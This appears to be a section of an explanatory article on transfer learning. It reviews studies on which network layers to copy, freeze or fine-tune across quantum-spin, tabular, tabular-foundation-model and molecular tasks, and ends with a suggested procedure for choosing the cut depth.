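A problem from quantum physics comes closer to having inputs with no structure. It concerns a chain of L quantum spins, each in a local magnetic field of random strength. When the fields are weak, the spins exchange energy and information along the chain. When the fields are strong enough, the chain can stay close to its starting state, a behaviour called many-body localization. Physicists track the change with *indicators* such as the spacing between neighbouring energy levels, the entanglement between the two halves of the chain, and how far an uneven distribution of spin evens out. Calculating these exactly requires a matrix whose size grows exponentially with L.

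In *Scalable approach to many-body localization via quantum data*, Gresch, Bittel and Kliesch (2022) trained a network to estimate the indicators from the local fields alone. The fields are independent random draws from one range, so apart from their overall strength they have no pattern for an early layer to learn. A recurrent network reads them in order and summarises the chain in two numbers. A fully connected network with ten hidden units then computes the indicators from those two numbers.

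To test whether the two features were general, Gresch and colleagues trained the whole network on the energy spacing and the entanglement, froze the recurrent part, and trained a new head to predict the third indicator. They scored it by

1 / (2 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation that the prediction explains. The score is 1 for a perfect prediction and 1/2 for always guessing the average. The frozen features did as well as a network trained from scratch on the third indicator, and as well as one trained on all three at once. The differences were within statistical error, and holding out either of the other indicators gave similar results.

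Transfer worked here without structured inputs because all three indicators describe the same physical change. Theories of shared features assume outputs that are related in this way. This also makes it an easy case, since an indicator of something else might have needed other features.

With more than two features in the feature vector, the network estimated the indicators it had trained on more accurately, but transfer became much worse. A narrow layer probably forces the network to keep only what all its outputs need, while a wider one has room for details that help just one of them. In Harun and colleagues' image classifiers, strong compression in late layers was associated with poor transfer, possibly because their target tasks needed details the training labels ignored, whereas these indicators seem to depend on the same two numbers. The narrow layer is also a simple solution to the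 architectural problem, because Gresch and colleagues built the landmark into the network themselves.

### Transfer between tables

For ordinary tables, the method to beat is *gradient-boosted decision trees*, in which each small tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. In *Transfer Learning with Deep Tabular Models*, Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks that reuse features can beat these trees when target data are scarce. They used hospital records of 34,925 patients, with 172 columns, mostly laboratory results, and 12 diagnoses to predict. They pretrained on 11 diagnoses together, transferred to the twelfth using 4 to 200 patients, and repeated this with each diagnosis as the target.

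They tried four architectures, including an MLP and FT-Transformer, a transformer that turns each column into a token. For each one, they froze or fine-tuned the copied layers and added either a linear head or a small MLP head. Pretrained networks beat the trees on average rank over the 12 diagnoses at every data size, most clearly with 4 to 20 patients.

Levin and colleagues also let the trees use the source data through stacking. They trained trees on the 11 source diagnoses and gave those trees' predictions to the target trees as extra columns. This helped, but the pretrained networks still did better. The network's features therefore seem to contain more than its 11 outputs do, which is evidence against the idea that training on a few outputs produces no reusable features. However, the comparison also switches from trees to networks, and ranks don't show how large the gains were.

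Levin and colleagues always kept the whole feature extractor and varied only the head and the freezing, so their results are less informative about where to cut the network. An MLP head worked well with every architecture, whether the copied layers were frozen or not. A linear head was competitive for FT-Transformer when the whole network was fine-tuned. Most probe sweeps use a linear head on frozen features, which isn't among the combinations they recommend. The last features may therefore hold useful information in a form that a linear head can't use.

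Pretraining with labels beat two methods without labels. One trained the network to fill in a randomly hidden column, and the other was a contrastive method like SimCLR. Filling in columns was about as good as training from scratch when target data were very scarce, and worse with more data. Huang and colleagues found a similar result with radar images, where features learned by reconstruction transferred badly from the upper layers. Levin and colleagues suggest that methods without labels are less developed for tables than for images.

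All these experiments used the same columns in the source and target tables. To deal with a column that exists only in the target table, they used a four-step method:

1. Pretrain a network on the source table without the column.
2. Fine-tune it on the target rows to predict the missing column from the others.
3. Use it to fill in estimated values of that column for every source row.
4. Pretrain again on the completed source table, then transfer to the target task as usual.

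If the target table lacks the column instead, a network trained on the source table can fill it in directly. In both cases, estimated values gave better results than leaving out the column, but worse results overall than the real values. Levin and colleagues chose columns that were important in tree models, so the test shows that losing even one useful column can hurt. The method also needs most columns to match, so it addresses a much easier problem than transferring from hospital records to house prices.

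### Models pretrained on many tables

*Tabular foundation models* are transformers whose weights aren't tied to particular columns, so the same network can run on hospital records or house prices. They take a whole table as input, with labels for only some rows, and predict the missing labels without any change to their weights. Developers usually pretrain them on large numbers of artificial tables. Researchers have probed several of them layer by layer.

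In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) compared three of these models on 49 classification datasets. For each table, they fitted a simple classifier to a layer's vectors for the labelled rows and tested it on the other rows. TabPFNv2 gives every cell its own token and has 12 layers, numbered from 0. Accuracy stayed near chance for most of the network, then jumped from 0.47 after layer 8 to 0.78 after layer 9. TabICLv2 first uses a small network to compress each row into one vector, and a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 0.824 after the first of its 12 main blocks. The two models are about equally accurate overall (0.854 and 0.864), so the depth at which class information becomes readable depends heavily on the design.

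In TabPFNv2, a new linear classifier on the last layer's features scored only 0.582 on a subset of 42 datasets, compared with 0.78 at layer 9. At layer 9, each unlabelled row attends sharply to a few similar labelled rows, and an attention-weighted vote among their labels reproduces most of the model's predictions. The prediction is encoded more in the pattern of attention than in the positions of the vectors. TabICLv2 behaves more like an image classifier, since assigning each row to the class with the nearest mean in the last layer gives almost the model's full accuracy. The same rule scores only 0.523 on TabPFNv2.

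Biloš and colleagues also disabled parts of the networks. When they removed one component of TabPFNv2's first block, a classifier already fitted at layer 9 lost 37.6 points, but one refitted after the change still recovered labels above chance. In TabICLv2, switching off the last part of the row-compressing network lowered an already fitted classifier to 0.555, but a refitted one reached 0.752, compared with 0.812 in the intact model. Most of the information survived in a form the old classifier couldn't use. This looks like co-adaptation, and it means a head can fail on good features when the layers below it change.

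The boundary is more gradual in a newer and larger model, TabPFN-3. In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate classifier to each of the model's 24 main layers. Average accuracy on 72 datasets rose from 82.2% at layer 2 to 85.6% at layer 23. The layers in between remove about a fifth of the errors, but no single depth separates useful layers from useless ones.

In these models, the depth at which further computation stops helping can differ between rows of the same table. For 72.2% of rows, the predicted class had settled by layer 9 and didn't change again. The later layers helped most with ambiguous rows, where the nearest row of another class is about as close as the nearest row of the same class.

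TabPFN-3 also compresses its representations near the output. Gong and colleagues counted the directions needed to cover 90% of the variance. The count rose in the early layers, stayed high through the middle and fell at the end. Datasets with a sharper fall also had a larger increase in class separation, which resembles neural collapse. The same architecture with random weights gave a different curve, so the pattern comes from training.

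Earlier studies of smaller models fit this picture. *Early Stopping Tabular In-Context Learning* (2025) trained a separate output head for each layer of TabPFN and found that layer 5 could match the last layer's average accuracy on 34 small datasets. Reading the intermediate layers through the original output head worked much less well. *Towards Understanding Layer Contributions in Tabular In-Context Learning Models* (2025) found that TabICL and the first TabPFN could stop early, while TabPFNv2 needed several of its intermediate layers, which agrees with its late jump in readability. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) used tables generated from z = a·b + c and found that probes could recover a·b from the middle layers. Later layers mostly reshaped the solution into the form the output head needs.

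*LimiX-2* (2026), by the LimiX Team at Stable AI and Tsinghua University, describes a 24-block transformer trained both to fill in hidden cells and to predict a label. The head that fills in cells reads a shallow block, while the classification and regression heads read the last one. The team's reason is that reconstructing a cell needs local detail. Probing results from images and language also suggest that different tasks need different depths, but the design alone doesn't prove that these are the right depths.

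LimiX-2 also has ways around the other two difficulties. All columns pass through the same encoder, so the model adds a short code to each one to tell similar columns apart without relying on their order. For regression, it doesn't output a single number. It divides the range of possible answers into 5,000 bins and predicts a probability for each, then computes

prediction = Σᵢ pᵢ cᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of bin i and cᵢ is its centre. The last layer therefore has to support a whole distribution of possible answers. LimiX-2 ranks first on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real tables, although the ranking can't separate the effect of these choices from those of a larger model and more varied training data.

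### Giving each layer its own freedom to move

All these experiments either freeze a layer or let it train freely. Abba, Williams and Reich (2022), in *A penalized complexity prior for deep Bayesian transfer learning*, replace this choice with a graded one. Their method is Bayesian. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the weights before the network has seen any target data, and updates it with the target examples. The prior for layer i is

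θᵢ ~ Normal(θ̂ᵢ, τᵢ I), with τᵢ = τ cᵢ and Σᵢ cᵢ = 1

where θᵢ is the list of the layer's weights on the target task, θ̂ᵢ is the same list after source training, and I is the identity matrix, so every weight in the layer has the same variance τᵢ. The global scale τ sets how far the network may move from the source, and the shares cᵢ divide that freedom among the layers.

For fixed τᵢ, the prior has the same effect as adding a penalty to the training loss:

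Σᵢ ‖θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ‖² / (2τᵢ)

A τᵢ close to zero heavily penalizes any movement and effectively freezes the layer, while a large τᵢ lets the layer train freely. A hard cut after layer k is the special case in which τᵢ is zero up to layer k and very large above it.

The target data determine τ and the shares, but τ needs a prior of its own. Abba and colleagues choose it so that the network stays close to the source model until the data give a reason to leave. They measure the distance between the two models by

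d = √(2 KL)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They give d an exponential distribution, which makes zero the most likely value and larger distances steadily less likely. Individual weights have no meaning by themselves, so when they have only a single estimate of the source weights they compute d from the network's predictions. For small changes in the weights, this gives approximately

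d² = average over the target inputs x of [τ a(x) − ln(1 + τ a(x))]

where a(x) measures how strongly the prediction at x responds to the copied weights, relative to the weights of the new head. The same τ therefore counts as a larger departure in a network whose predictions are sensitive to its copied layers.

The test used simulated tabular data with 30 columns. The source answer is a cosine of the average of the first 15 columns, plus noise, and the target answer uses the first 15 + k columns, so a larger k makes the tasks less alike. The networks had four hidden layers and were trained on 1,000 source examples. The table gives the mean squared error on the target task.

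| Extra columns (k) | Target examples | Ordinary network, from scratch | Ordinary network, fine-tuned from source | Bayesian network, no source | Bayesian network, prior centred on source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 | 1.94 | 1.33 | 1.85 | 1.09 |
| 0 | 70 | 1.62 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 30 | 1.95 | 2.05 | 1.91 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 70 | 1.73 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 30 | 2.13 | 2.47 | 1.88 | 1.93 |
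| 15 | 70 | 1.73 | 1.85 | 1.22 | 1.42 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because the Bayesian network often beats the ordinary one even without source data. When the tasks are identical, centring the prior on the source weights removes 35% to 41% of the error. When the tasks differ most, it doesn't help, and with 70 examples it raises the error from 1.22 to 1.42. In principle the method could learn to ignore the source, but 70 examples don't seem to be enough. With 30 examples and k = 15, though, it does much less damage than ordinary fine-tuning, which is 0.34 worse than training from scratch.

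They then applied the method to *band gaps*, the energy between a material's highest occupied electron state and its lowest empty one, which affects how well the material conducts electricity. The source data were 62,000 molecules and the target data were molecular crystals, whose band gaps take longer to compute. The network received 1,260 numbers describing each structure and had hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. With 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 target examples, the method had a lower error than freezing the hidden layers, fine-tuning the whole network, or using a Bayesian network with a less specific prior on each τᵢ.

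The estimated shares were 0.05 for each hidden layer and 0.90 for the output layer. Abba and colleagues conclude that the hidden layers stay close to the source and the output layer departs from it. If so, the estimates put the boundary in its customary place, just before the output layer, without anyone setting it there. But a share limits how far each weight can move, and the first layer has 161,408 parameters while the output layer has 65. Multiplying each count by its share shows that the prior allows the first layer about 140 times as much total squared movement as the output layer. Many small changes could alter the first layer's features considerably, so the shares are weaker evidence of a boundary than they appear.

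### Molecules

Molecules have plenty of structure, since atoms and bonds follow the same rules everywhere. The difficulty is that the pretraining task can be very different from the target task. In *Unlocking Chemical Insights*, Pinto (2025) tested five pretrained models on 22 drug properties, such as absorption in the gut, toxicity to the liver and how quickly the body clears the drug. One model had learned to fill in hidden parts of molecules written as text. Three had learned to predict energies and forces in inorganic materials, which have little to do with drugs.

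Pinto first froze each model and passed each layer's output to TabPFNv2, which served as a ready-made classifier or regressor. The best intermediate layer beat the last one in 81% of the 110 model-task pairs, with an average gain of 5.4%. Pinto then discarded the layers above a chosen depth and fine-tuned the rest with a small new head. The best intermediate depth beat the full network in about 71% of pairs, with an average gain of 8.5%.

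These percentages overstate the case for intermediate layers. The models have between 4 and 15 layers, so by chance a layer other than the last would be best in about 84% of pairs. The observed 81% and 71% are both lower, so the last layer was best more often than chance would predict. Pinto also ran each experiment only once and appears to have chosen the best layer by its test score, which would inflate the gains. The largest average gain, 33.8%, was on a dataset of only 667 compounds, used to predict how long a drug stays in the body.

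No single depth was best across the study's models and tasks, so the results don't support a fixed rule like the 60% rule for language models. For each pair of model and task, Pinto also measured how well a layer's frozen score predicted its score after fine-tuning. The median correlation was 0.60 and the mean was 0.41, so a frozen sweep can narrow the search but can't choose the depth reliably. Fine-tuning a shortened network takes less computation, which may be reason enough to choose one when scores are about equal.

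### Finding a cut without landmarks

Together, these results suggest a procedure for a fully connected network with no obvious place to cut:

1. Check that the source and target inputs mean the same thing. If a few columns are missing, estimate them as Levin and colleagues did. If most columns differ, don't copy the first layer, and consider a tabular foundation model instead.
2. Train the same architecture from scratch on the target data, several times with different random weights. This gives a baseline and shows how much the results vary by chance.
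3. For each depth k, copy and freeze the first k layers, train the rest on the target task, and score the result on validation data.
4. Repeat step 3 with frozen random layers whose weights have the same scale as the copied ones. A random nonlinear layer can make a problem easier for the layers above it, so copied layers have to beat random ones before the source task can take the credit.
5. Fine-tune the whole copied network as well, since a frozen layer may do badly only because the layers around it can't adapt.

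The results might look like one of the two cases below, which use invented error values. Lower is better, and training from scratch gives an error of 1.00, varying by about 0.03 between runs.

| Frozen layers | Copied, case A | Copied, case B | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.90 |

In case A, the first three layers are equally good within the noise, and the fourth is much worse. It is best to cut after layer 3, because that leaves the fewest weights to train without losing accuracy. Magill and colleagues' networks had this kind of boundary.

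In case B, each extra frozen layer raises the error a little. Cutting after layer 1 gives the lowest error, but the copied layers 2 and 3 are far better than random ones, and retraining them from scratch discards what they learned. Graded updates suit this case better. The penalty from Abba and colleagues' prior can hold early layers close to their source weights and let later ones change more. A simpler version trains the copied layers with a smaller learning rate than the new ones. Abba and colleagues cite a study of image networks that recommends a ratio of one tenth by default.
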